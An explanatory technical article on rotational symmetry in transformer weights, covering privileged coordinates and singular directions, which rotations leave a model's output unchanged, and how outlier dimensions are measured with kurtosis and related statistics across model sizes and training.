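# Rotational Symmetry in Transformer Weights and How Training Privileges Some Directions

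## What it means for a direction to be privileged

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. The vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model's layers change step by step, and each position in the list is a coordinate. In theory no coordinate should differ from the rest, because rotating all the vectors and rotating the model's weights to match produces a network that gives the same output for every input. In trained transformers, however, a few coordinates take extreme values, and the weight matrices amplify some directions much more than others. Researchers call both these coordinates and these directions "privileged", although the two have different origins and rotating the model affects them differently.

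### The residual stream and the matrices around it

The usual description of a transformer's interior comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector x of length d, the model width. A series of blocks follows. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (a small network that works on each token separately). Neither layer replaces x. Each computes something from x and adds the result back:

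x ← x + f(x)

The running sum is called the residual stream. It carries results from early layers to later ones but does no processing itself. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. The stream's width d is a few hundred in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

Apart from a normalization step that rescales x, layers interact with the stream only through matrix multiplication. A layer "reads" when it multiplies x by a matrix to get an internal vector, usually of a different length. It "writes" when it multiplies an internal vector by another matrix and adds the product to x. The query, key and value matrices of attention read, and so do the input matrices of the MLP and the unembedding. The embedding, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix write. A reading matrix has d columns, one for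 each coordinate of the stream, and a writing matrix has d rows. If a column of a reading matrix is unusually large, the layer responds strongly to the corresponding coordinate.

### Rotations and singular directions

A basis is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to make every vector in a space, each in exactly one way. A vector's coordinates depend on the basis. The standard basis vectors, (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, point along the axes. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix R changes to another set of perpendicular axes of unit length. A matrix R is orthogonal if RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by R preserves all lengths and angles, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

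The singular value decomposition describes what a matrix does without relying on the standard axes. Any matrix W factors as

W = UΣVᵀ

where, in the notation of Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, U and V are orthogonal and Σ is zero except for the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal. Multiplying a vector by W then happens in steps. Vᵀ finds how much of the vector lies along each input direction v₁, v₂, …, the columns of V. Σ multiplies each of those amounts by its singular value. U sends the results out along the output directions u₁, u₂, …, so that Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. The vᵢ and uᵢ are the singular directions of W.

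Two small matrices show how this differs from looking at coordinates. Let A be the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1), and let B be the matrix that rotates its input by 45 degrees and then applies A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (2.12, −2.12) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Column lengths | 3 and 1 | 2.24 and 2.24 |
| Singular values | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Input direction amplified most | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |

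Both matrices stretch one input direction by 3 and the perpendicular direction by 1. In A, the direction stretched by 3 lies on a coordinate axis, so the columns have lengths 3 and 1. In B, it lies between the axes and the columns have equal lengths, so neither input coordinate stands out. Rotating the input by Rᵀ before applying B still gives the same output as applying A to the original input: B(Rᵀx) = Ax.

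Singular values must also differ for the singular directions to be meaningful. The matrix diag(3, 3) stretches all directions equally, so any perpendicular pair can serve as its singular directions.

### Why no coordinate should stand out

Interpretability researchers generally assume that a model represents a property of its input, called a "feature", as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction for gender. That direction has no reason to line up with a coordinate axis. One could apply any invertible matrix to all the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, and the model would be the same with entirely different coordinates. Similarly, one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model by rotating all the matrices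 that read from or write to it together, as *ARO* (2026) describes for current architectures.

If nothing ties features to the axes, the natural guess is that each feature points in a random direction. The squares of the d coordinates of a length-1 feature vector add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, use this as the expected size for a stream with no special axes. At a width of 4,096, it is 1/64, or about 0.016. Coordinates vary by chance, but even the largest of the 4,096 will seldom exceed five times the typical size. A stream vector is a sum of many features, and adding many randomly oriented vectors gives another vector with its length spread over all the coordinates.

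The starting weights favour no coordinate either. A common recipe, which Jeong and colleagues follow for their small transformer, draws each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The probability of drawing a given matrix W then depends only on the sum of its squared entries. Rotation leaves that sum alone, so W and WR are equally likely, and nobody who received an untrained matrix could tell whether someone had rotated it beforehand. (Uniformly distributed starting weights, which the same authors use for a simpler network, lack this exact invariance, but they do not single out any individual coordinate.)

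Other vectors inside a transformer do have special axes by design. The hidden units of an MLP pass through an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it shortens (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the same vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged. Because the function's effect depends on the axes, it can encourage features to align with them. In the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, "privileged basis" originally meant that some aspect of the architecture encourages this alignment. They counted tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having such a basis, and the residual stream, queries, keys and values as having none. They concluded that it makes little sense to study single coordinates of the residual stream as though they were neurons.

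Some direct evidence suggests that features land in arbitrary directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers that share an architecture but come from separate training runs. A sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into candidate features) fitted to one model fails completely on another. It works again once a single fitted rotation aligns the two models' activations, and in Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, it recovers 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The fitted rotations look like uniform random draws from all possible rotations. The paper presents this as a first approximation for small models only, and its statistics would barely change if a handful of the several hundred coordinates were special.

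### The coordinates that stand out anyway

*BERT Busters* (2021) had already found a small number of such special coordinates, called outlier dimensions, in six models of the BERT family and four other transformers, including GPT-2. In BERT, they emerge early in training, and disabling them badly damages performance, even though this changes less than 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. Later work on larger language models reported coordinates with values up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate.

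Elhage, Lasenby and Olah separated the question of what the outliers represent from the question of why they sit on coordinate axes, even though there is no architectural reason for them to. In their model, which had 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates. When they viewed the same activations in a randomly rotated frame, the extreme values disappeared and the distribution became almost exactly Gaussian. They also rotated the weights of a version of the model whose normalization step has no preferred axes. The test loss, about 3.02, changed by less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

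The trained network works equally well in any frame, yet the frame it was trained in is statistically recognizable. Something in training must distinguish the axes. The paper's provisional explanation was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each stored weight separately.

This result changed the meaning of the term. A basis now counts as privileged if activations or weights look different along its axes than along random directions, whether or not the architecture explains the difference.

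### Privileged coordinates and privileged singular directions

The outliers concern the axes along which a computer stores the weights. A weight matrix can also have special directions that don't depend on how the weights are stored, because training on data has made the matrix respond strongly to them. B in the example above has such a direction but no special input coordinate. A has a special direction that lies along its special input coordinate.

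Rotating the whole model separates the two. Replace every stream vector x by Rx, every reading matrix W by WRᵀ, and every writing matrix W by RW. A reading matrix still produces the same result, since WRᵀRx = Wx. Its decomposition becomes

WRᵀ = UΣ(RV)ᵀ

Rotating the residual stream by R leaves the singular values unchanged and turns each input singular direction v into Rv. The activations rotate by the same R, so the angle between a singular direction and any feature stays the same. The coordinate axes do not rotate, so they lose whatever made them special. For example, if a stream of width 4,096 has a single large value of 64 on one coordinate, a random rotation spreads it into values of magnitude around 1 across all coordinates.

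The vector still has length 64 after that rotation. An outlier coordinate therefore means that the stream is very large in some direction and that this direction lies on an axis. Only the second fact depends on the frame. An explanation of why the axes are special may not explain the size, and vice versa.

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of structure in the attention weights of 11 pretrained models. To test the coordinates, they measured the lengths of the columns of reading matrices and the rows of writing matrices, and flagged any more than four standard deviations above the mean. In all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 2533 stands out in the query matrices and coordinate 1512 in the attention output matrices. A random rotation would erase these outliers, just as it evens out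 the columns of A.

A leading singular direction is not necessarily privileged, because every matrix has one, trained or not. Even a random square Gaussian matrix amplifies its top direction about twice as much as an average direction. A singular direction would count as privileged if its singular value were too large for a random matrix, or if it aligned with something outside the matrix. Dewage and colleagues tested the sizes against the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the spread of singular values in a purely random matrix. By their threshold, about 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values of an average query matrix in LLaMA-2-7B are outliers. This is over a third of the total, which is hard to interpret as a short list of special directions. They call the threshold approximate, since even the bulk of the singular values in trained matrices does not follow the random law.

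Agreement between layers is more persuasive. Jeong and colleagues compared the leading singular direction on the side facing the residual stream between neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.82 for query matrices and 0.89 for attention output matrices, compared with about 0.012 for two random directions of that width. For value matrices it was only 0.13. In a simpler 16-layer network that they trained themselves, the average rose during training from 0.04, which is chance level for its width, to 0.96. Rotating the coordinate frame does not change these cosines, so a high value does not show whether the shared direction lies on an axis. A single outlier coordinate with large columns in every layer could also produce a high value.

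Training also changes the combined effect of many layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the local linear responses of all the layers of OLMo 3 7B and measured the effective number of singular directions over which the product spreads its amplification. This number was about 326 in the untrained model and about 42 after pretraining. Stacking randomly initialized layers already narrows the response to a fraction of the model's width, and training narrows it much further.

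Alignment with a feature would be even stronger evidence that a direction has a function. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports signs of this alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia. The paper notes that this is surprising because singular directions are perpendicular to each other, so several features can match them only if the features are nearly perpendicular too.

There is no settled standard for calling a direction privileged. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from the unembedding vector of the token that the model predicts and orders the remaining directions by how much activations vary along them across prompts. In a post about that work, Guda argues that privileged geometry must at least be statistically distinct, and that this ordering goes further because it also predicts the effects of disturbing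 the model. Scrambling the highest-variance directions changed the next token for 64 per cent of prompts, whereas scrambling a random subspace took about 23 tokens on average to change the output. Some of that gap is expected, since scrambling directions with more variance generally moves the vector further, and Guda grants that the random control is not clean. The predicted token's direction also lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, which is unremarkable because two random directions in several thousand dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart. Whether or not the ordering counts as privileged, the unembedding vectors and the directions of variance rotate with the model, so the ordering belongs with the singular directions and not with the outlier coordinates.

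## Which rotations leave a transformer's output unchanged

Rotating the residual stream and its weight matrices together leaves the transformer's output exactly unchanged, provided that the normalization steps treat all directions alike. Attention heads can also be rotated internally without affecting the stream. Parts of the architecture or training recipe that break these symmetries could distinguish one coordinate from another.

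### Rotating the residual stream

The proof follows one token's vector through the rotated model, in which write matrices are RW and read matrices are WRᵀ.

1. The embedding is a write matrix, so the stream starts as Rx instead of x. If the model adds a position vector p, that vector rotates too: Rx + Rp = R(x + p).
2. RMSNorm, the normalization step in most current models, divides x by its root-mean-square size, ‖x‖/√d. Since ‖Rx‖ = ‖x‖, the rotated model divides by the same number, and RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x).
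3. The layer reads the normalized vector, n. The rotations cancel, because (WRᵀ)(Rn) = Wn. Queries, keys, values and MLP inputs are therefore the same as before, and so is the internal vector h that the layer computes from them.
4. The layer writes RWh instead of Wh. The stream becomes Rx + RWh = R(x + Wh), which is the original result rotated by R.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for every layer. The unembedding is a read matrix, so it cancels the last R and gives the original scores.

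Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this result in *SliceGPT*, named it computational invariance, and used it to shrink language models. Their theorem also covers biases. A bias in a reading layer stays the same, because R has already cancelled, while a bias b that a layer adds to the stream becomes Rb. *ARO* expresses the symmetry compactly. If we transpose the read matrices so that every matrix has d rows, and place all the matrices side by side, rotating the model multiplies the combined matrix by R from the left.

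Step 4 works only if the old stream and the layer's output have the same rotation, so the embedding, all the layers and the unembedding must share one R. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block, because the activations at different blocks were not aligned, so they had to add a d × d matrix to the skip path (the route by which x bypasses a layer) to convert from each block's rotation to the next. *ARO* tested whether the rotation must be shared, using a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters. One shared rotation left the predicted next-token probabilities essentially unchanged. Giving each matrix its own random rotation changed them significantly, though much less than giving each its own random invertible matrix.

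### Folding away gains and mean subtraction

RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the next layer receives Gn instead of n. Stretching coordinate 1 before a rotation generally gives a different result from stretching it afterward, so step 2 no longer holds. Only a gain shared by all coordinates commutes with every rotation, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) relies on such a gain in its proof.

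Moving the gains into the read matrices fixes this in a finished model. Since W(Gn) = (WG)n, storing WG as the read matrix and setting all the gains to 1 leaves the output unchanged. The new read matrix then rotates to WGRᵀ. The gains of the last normalization go into the unembedding in the same way. A model that uses one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding then needs two separate matrices, because only the unembedding is multiplied by the gains.

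Folding requires a read matrix directly after the gains, so *QuaRot* (2024) assumes a "pre-norm" design, which normalizes the input to each layer but does not normalize the skip path. If a model also normalizes a layer's output before adding it to the stream, no read matrix directly follows those gains, and an exact rotation would have to replace them with a full matrix, RGRᵀ.

LayerNorm, the older normalization step, also subtracts the mean of the d coordinates before dividing and adds a learned offset afterwards. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by

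C = I − (1/d)·11ᵀ

where 1 is the vector of ones. This removes whatever part of x lies along (1, 1, …, 1), so, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, LayerNorm singles out that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction to an earlier point. They replace every write matrix W by CW and do the same to the embedding and the biases that layers add to the stream. Everything that enters the stream then has mean zero, and subtracting the mean again does nothing. An offset β contributes a constant Wβ to the next read, which one can add to that layer's bias. What remains is RMSNorm, and every rotation works again.

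Even without this step, mean subtraction removes little rotational freedom. Rotations that leave the all-ones direction unchanged commute with C, and they account for all but d − 1 of the rotation space's dimensions. The all-ones direction also makes the same angle with every axis, so subtracting the mean cannot favour one coordinate over another, whereas unequal gains can. In *ARO*'s test, switching to LayerNorm without any folding changed the predictions very little, but the model was untrained. Gains normally start at 1, and the mean of a random vector is a tiny part of its length, so a trained model with uneven gains could behave differently.

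### Why normalization allows only rotations

Without normalization, any invertible matrix M could replace R, with MW for the write matrices and WM⁻¹ for the read matrices. RMSNorm rules out most of these. The read matrix WM⁻¹ now receives √d·Mx/‖Mx‖ and returns

√d·Wx/‖Mx‖

instead of √d·Wx/‖x‖. If M doubles coordinate 1 and leaves the others alone, the layer's response to a vector along coordinate 1 falls by half, while its response to a vector along coordinate 2 stays the same. The output is safe for every x only if M changes all lengths by the same factor, which makes M a rotation times a constant. The constant has no effect, because RMSNorm divides it out again (apart from a tiny number that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero).

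*DOTResize* (2025) works around this limit by splitting an invertible matrix into an orthogonal factor and a triangular one. Only the orthogonal factor passes through the normalization, and the triangular factor goes into the matrix that follows.

### A worked example

In this example, the stream has width 2 and the MLP has one hidden ReLU neuron. The stream is x = (7, 1), and the gains are 2 and 1. The read matrix is the single row (1, 1), which becomes (2, 1) after folding in the gains. The write matrix is the column (1, −2), and the rotation R has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

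| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (7, 1) | (3.4, 6.2) |
| Root-mean-square size | 5 | 5 |
| Normalized stream | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.68, 1.24) |
| Read matrix, gains folded in | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Value of the neuron | 3 | 3 |
| Write matrix | (1, −2) | (2.2, −0.4) |
| Stream after the layer | (10, −5) | (10, 5) |

The neuron has the same value in both models, and rotating (10, −5) by R gives (10, 5). If the gains had not been moved, the rotated read matrix would have been (−0.2, 1.4), and the neuron's value would have been about 1.46 instead of 3.

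### Inside attention heads

An attention head multiplies n by W_Q and W_K to get a query q and a key k, whose length d_h is often 64 or 128. The attention score between two tokens depends only on the dot product qᵀk. One can therefore choose any invertible d_h × d_h matrix T and replace W_Q by TW_Q and W_K by (T⁻¹)ᵀW_K. The score stays the same:

(Tq)ᵀ(T⁻¹)ᵀk = qᵀTᵀ(T⁻¹)ᵀk = qᵀk

A similar change works for values. The head averages the value vectors of different tokens and multiplies the result by the output matrix W_O. Averaging is linear, so replacing W_V with TW_V and W_O with W_OT⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. This T can differ from the one for queries and keys, and both can differ between heads.

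*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) cites a theorem that these maps, together with reordering the heads, are the only symmetries of a plain attention layer, except in special cases. One such case is two heads with the same product of query and key weights. These cases almost never occur with random or trained weights.

Many of these maps change the size of the weights. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K preserves every score, but it quadruples the sum of squared query weights and divides the sum for the key weights by 4. Only orthogonal T preserve both sums whatever the weights are. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) counts d_h(d_h − 1)/2 dimensions for each group of rotations, with one group per head for queries and keys and another for values and outputs. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2,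 this comes to 580,608 dimensions over all heads, or about 0.5 per cent of the parameter count.

A non-orthogonal map T can change a query matrix's leading singular direction, the input direction it amplifies most. For example, W_Q = diag(3, 1) amplifies the first input direction most. Applying T = diag(1/3, 1) turns W_Q into the identity matrix, which amplifies all directions equally, and moves the factor of 3 into the key matrix. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a quantity that changes under such a map is a property of the parameters and not of the function the model computes. By this standard, the leading singular direction of a query matrix is a property of the trained weights, and a claim about the head's function should rest on the product W_QᵀW_K. The subspace of the residual stream that the head reads from does not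 depend on T.

### What rotary encoding and other features remove

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key. It divides the d_h coordinates into pairs and turns each pair in its own plane, at its own rate per position. If P_τ is the combined rotation for a distance of τ tokens, the score becomes qᵀP_τk. Yao and colleagues show what this requires of T. Inserting T as before gives

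qᵀTᵀP_τ(T⁻¹)ᵀk

which equals the original score for all queries and keys only if TᵀP_τ = P_τTᵀ. This must hold at every distance. When all the planes turn at different rates, the only maps that satisfy it rotate and scale each plane separately. Each plane has one angle and one scale factor, so d_h²  free dimensions shrink to d_h. If several planes turn at the same rate, T can also mix them with each other.

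Tran and colleagues prove that no other transformations leave the output unchanged, again apart from special weights and the reordering of heads. Position encodings that add a vector to the input do not reduce the freedom to transform the weights. Rotary encoding does not restrict the transformations of values and outputs. It also does not restrict the rotation of the residual stream, because R cancels before the model forms the queries and keys.

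In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues classed queries and keys as vectors without a privileged basis. Rotary encoding changes this because it rotates queries and keys in planes defined by fixed pairs of coordinates. This privileges the pairs, but neither coordinate within a pair.

Some models also apply RMSNorm to queries and keys. The argument from the residual stream then applies inside the head, so T must be a rotation times a constant. The query and key weights can have different constants, because each normalization removes its own. Gains restrict T more here than in the stream, because they are followed by a dot product instead of a read matrix that could absorb them. With unequal gains, generally only sign changes and reorderings of coordinates remain, besides the two constants. Rotary encoding reduces these further, for example to quarter turns within each plane.

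For a head of width 128 with its own key and value matrices, the free dimensions are as follows.

| | All allowed maps | Maps that keep weight norms fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Query–key, plain | 16,384 | 8,128 |
| Query–key, rotary encoding | 128 | 64 |
| Query–key, RMSNorm without gains | 8,130 | 8,128 |
| Query–key, rotary encoding and RMSNorm without gains | 66 | 64 |
| Value–output | 16,384 | 8,128 |

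Trainable biases don't remove the rotational symmetry, because they can change together with the weights. For example, a query bias b becomes Tb. Silverstein and colleagues added untrainable query and value biases, resampled for each batch, to give each head a preferred direction. With these biases, rotating the weights no longer preserves the attention scores, because the biases do not rotate with them.

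Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so all the query heads in a group must use the same T. This leaves one rotation per group instead of one per head, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows for queries and keys and *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows for values and outputs. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) combines the effects of sharing and rotary encoding. A layer with 32 query heads of width 128 has 524,288 free query–key dimensions in the plain design, but 1,024 with 8 groups and rotary encoding.

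### Why hidden neurons can be reordered but not rotated

The hidden neurons of an MLP have an elementwise nonlinearity σ between the read matrix and the write matrix. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, state the condition for a matrix M to pass through it:

M⁻¹σ(Mz) = σ(z) for every z

Reordering the neurons always satisfies this condition, because σ applies the same function to every coordinate, but rotations generally don't. Even a quarter turn, which maps each axis onto another, fails with ReLU because it reverses a sign. It takes (1, 1) to (−1, 1), ReLU changes that to (0, 1), and turning back gives (1, 0) instead of (1, 1).

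With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's input by any positive number and divide its output weights by the same number without changing the output. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that this does not work with GELU, a smoother function common in language models. Many newer models use SwiGLU, which multiplies a nonlinear "gate" by a second, linear signal. One can scale the linear signal and compensate in the write matrix, but one cannot scale the gate.

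One can still rotate the hidden vector after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in the write matrix. But *GaugeQuant* notes that the weights cannot fully absorb such a rotation, so the model must compute part of it each time it runs.

### How much freedom the stream has

An orthogonal d × d matrix has d² entries. The equation RᵀR = I imposes d(d + 1)/2 separate conditions, since RᵀR is symmetric and its entries above the diagonal repeat those below. This leaves

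d² − d(d + 1)/2 = d(d − 1)/2

dimensions, or one angle for every pair of coordinates. For d = 4,096, the total is 8,386,560. Reflections double the set of allowed matrices but add no dimensions.

This number does not grow with depth, because all layers share the same R, but the freedom inside the heads does. In a model with 32 layers, each with 8 groups of width 128 and rotary encoding, the norm-preserving maps add 16,384 dimensions for queries and keys and 2,080,768 for values and outputs. Most of the rotational freedom in such a model is therefore in the residual stream.

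### Which parts of training depend on the axes

Two models with the same output need not train the same way. Kim took a partly trained model with 123.8 million parameters and, in pairs such as the query and key matrices, scaled one matrix up and the other down. The validation loss barely changed at first, but after further training the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 3.78 points higher than that of an unmodified copy. Multiplying a matrix by c divides its gradient by c, so the larger matrix gets a smaller gradient, although it would need a larger step to train as before.

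Rotations do not cause this mismatch. When a write matrix W becomes RW, its gradient also rotates by R and keeps its size. Several standard parts of training therefore work the same way in every frame:

- L2 weight decay shrinks all weights by the same factor, which commutes with R. The corresponding penalty is the sum of squared weights, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses the fact that orthogonal matrices leave this sum unchanged. A penalty on absolute values would depend on the axes, since (1, 0) has a total of 1 and the same vector turned by 45 degrees has a total of 1.41.
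- Global-norm gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its total length exceeds a limit. Rotation does not change that length. Clipping each gradient entry separately would depend on the axes.

Other ingredients do distinguish coordinates:

- Per-coordinate gains depend on the axes throughout training. Folding them away afterwards gives an equivalent model, but it does not undo their influence on how the weights developed.
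- Dropout sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training. If it acts on the stream, a signal on a single coordinate sometimes disappears completely, whereas a signal spread over thousands of coordinates loses a similar share each time. Ashkboos and colleagues can ignore dropout because finished models run without it.
- Elementwise nonlinearities distinguish the hidden neurons of the MLP, but they do not act on the stream and so do not directly single out any of its coordinates.

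## How privileged coordinates are detected, and how common they are

To test whether a trained model's coordinates are privileged, researchers compute a statistic on the residual stream, apply a random rotation to the same activations, and compute it again. Any clear difference between the two results must come from the choice of axes. Kurtosis, a common choice, indicates privileged coordinates even in models with only 60 million parameters. Where researchers have counted these coordinates, they make up less than 5 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions.

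### Four measures

The simplest measure is the number of coordinates that take large values. Elhage and colleagues treated any stream value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier and counted the coordinates with at least one outlier in a batch of 131,072 tokens. The count ranges from 0 to d, but it depends on the scale of the stream. With RMSNorm, multiplying everything that enters the stream by 10 would leave the model's output unchanged but push many more coordinates past the threshold.

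Kurtosis avoids this problem because it is a ratio. It measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token with coordinates x₁ to x_d and mean μ, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, define it as

κ = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

where both means run over the coordinates. The minimum is 1, a Gaussian distribution gives 3, and a vector with one dominant coordinate gives just under d.

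Elhage and colleagues explain why a stream without special axes should have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian. Drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling them to a vector of length 1 gives a random direction, so the coordinates of a random direction look like a Gaussian sample. If every feature points in a random direction, the stream vector is a weighted sum of such samples, and a sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian. The kurtosis of a single token varies by chance, by about 0.18 at a width of 768, so Elhage and colleagues average it over many tokens.

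This average ignores which coordinate was large for which token. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, combine the tokens first. They compute each coordinate's root-mean-square activation over n tokens,

sⱼ = √(mean of xⱼ² over tokens)

and then take

Kurt = mean of sⱼ⁴ / (mean of sⱼ²)²

over the coordinates. This runs from 1, when all coordinates are equally active, to d, when one dominates. Without special axes, the result lies between 1 and 3. It is near 1 if activations vary equally in all directions, and near 3 if they all lie along a single random direction.

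He and colleagues also use the max-to-median ratio, which is a token's largest absolute coordinate divided by its median absolute coordinate. They usually average this ratio over tokens. It is at least 1 and has no upper limit. For 768 Gaussian values, it is about 5.

### A worked example

Suppose a token in a model of width 768 has one coordinate at 30, and the other 767 are drawn from a standard Gaussian. The squares add up to about 900 + 767 = 1,667, or 2.17 per coordinate. The average fourth power of a standard Gaussian is 3, so the fourth powers add up to about 810,000 + 2,301 = 812,301, or 1,058 per coordinate. Dividing 1,058 by 2.17², with a small correction for the mean, gives a kurtosis of about 224.

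A random rotation spreads the value of 30 across all 768 coordinates, contributing about 30/√768 ≈ 1.1 in magnitude to each. The largest coordinate is then only about 5, and the kurtosis is about 3. Kurtosis also fell to almost exactly 3 in the trained model of Elhage and colleagues.

| Measure | Range | Original axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates above 6 | 0 to d | 1 | usually 0 |
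| Per-token kurtosis | 1 to just under d | 224 | 3 |
| Kurtosis of root-mean-square activations | 1 to d | 224 | 1.6 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 1 upwards | 44 | 5 |

The root-mean-square figures assume that every token has the same outlier. Their value after rotation is 1.6, an example of why the control is useful even when a measure's Gaussian value seems obvious.

### What a kurtosis of 3 leaves open

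An average kurtosis clearly above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, because randomly oriented features would give about 3 whatever they represented. Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 does not rule out a privileged basis. If each coordinate carried its own feature and all the features had Gaussian values, each axis would be meaningful but the kurtosis would still be 3. They think this is unlikely in practice because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning inactive on most tokens. Sparse features on the axes would produce heavy tails, which raise the kurtosis above 3.

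Kurtosis can also miss a weak outlier. If one of 768 coordinates averages 2 while the others average 0, all with a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis is about 3.02. Averaging each coordinate over a few thousand tokens would clearly reveal the outlier. Privileged axes can push kurtosis below 3. A vector whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, in equal numbers, has a kurtosis of 1, and a random rotation raises it to about 3.

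### Outliers and model size

The best-known claim about scale comes from *LLM.int8()* by Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022). They wanted to store and multiply numbers with 8 bits instead of 16, which works badly when a few values are far larger than the rest. In ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, they looked for coordinates that reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25 per cent of layers and at 6 per cent of token positions.

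As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of token positions with outliers rose from 35 to 75 per cent. At 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same 6 coordinates. No model had more than 7 outlier coordinates, but setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for removing 7 random coordinates.

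The paper's own data cast doubt on the sudden phase shift it describes. The spread of outliers was smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of parameter count. The number of outlier coordinates also increased steadily as perplexity fell, but not steadily as model size grew. The models on either side of the jump differ in data and software as well as size, since the 6-billion-parameter model is EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model is from Meta.

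Smaller models had outliers too. Dettmers and colleagues set their thresholds so that exactly one coordinate in their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would count as an outlier. In small models, outliers appeared in some layers for some sequences, while in large models they appeared in most layers or in none. Privileged coordinates therefore do not require a large model, though systematic outliers may require one, or at least a good one.

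Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in each layer of a much smaller model. This is consistent with the maximum of 7 because they counted every coordinate that ever exceeded 6, while Dettmers and colleagues counted only coordinates that did so repeatedly across layers and positions.

Kaul and colleagues trained four GPT-2-style models whose normalization used a single gain for all coordinates, so nothing in that step favoured an axis. Kurtosis, averaged over layers, rose with every increase in size:

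| Parameters | Width | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 512 | 314 | 78 |
| 130 million | 768 | 515 | 142 |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 820 | 162 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 1,657 | 352 |

For later tokens, kurtosis stays between 15 and 18 per cent of the width. Kaul and colleagues explain the growth with a simplified stream vector that has one outlier of size α on top of standard Gaussian noise. Its kurtosis is approximately

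κ ≈ (3 + α⁴/d) / (1 + α²/d)²

If α² is much larger than d, this is close to d. Setting α equal to d, which the paper calls a conservative assumption, gives about d − 4.

The prediction depends on outliers growing with the model. If α stays fixed, kurtosis eventually falls back to 3 as d grows. An outlier of 30 gives a kurtosis of 224 at a width of 768, but only about 135 at 4,096. The outliers did grow in these four models, from about 1,900 to 57,000 for the first token. However, the two larger models were also trained on more text (126 and 79 billion tokens, against 21 billion for the smallest), so width may not be the only reason.

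### Outliers during training

Gaussian starting weights favour no coordinate, so outliers must develop during training. He et al. tracked kurtosis in publicly available models and in their own 130-million-parameter models. It rose in both, though not always steadily, and sometimes peaked before training ended. Their measure of kurtosis runs from 1 to 768, so the increase of more than four orders of magnitude that they report for the 130-million-parameter models cannot be right.

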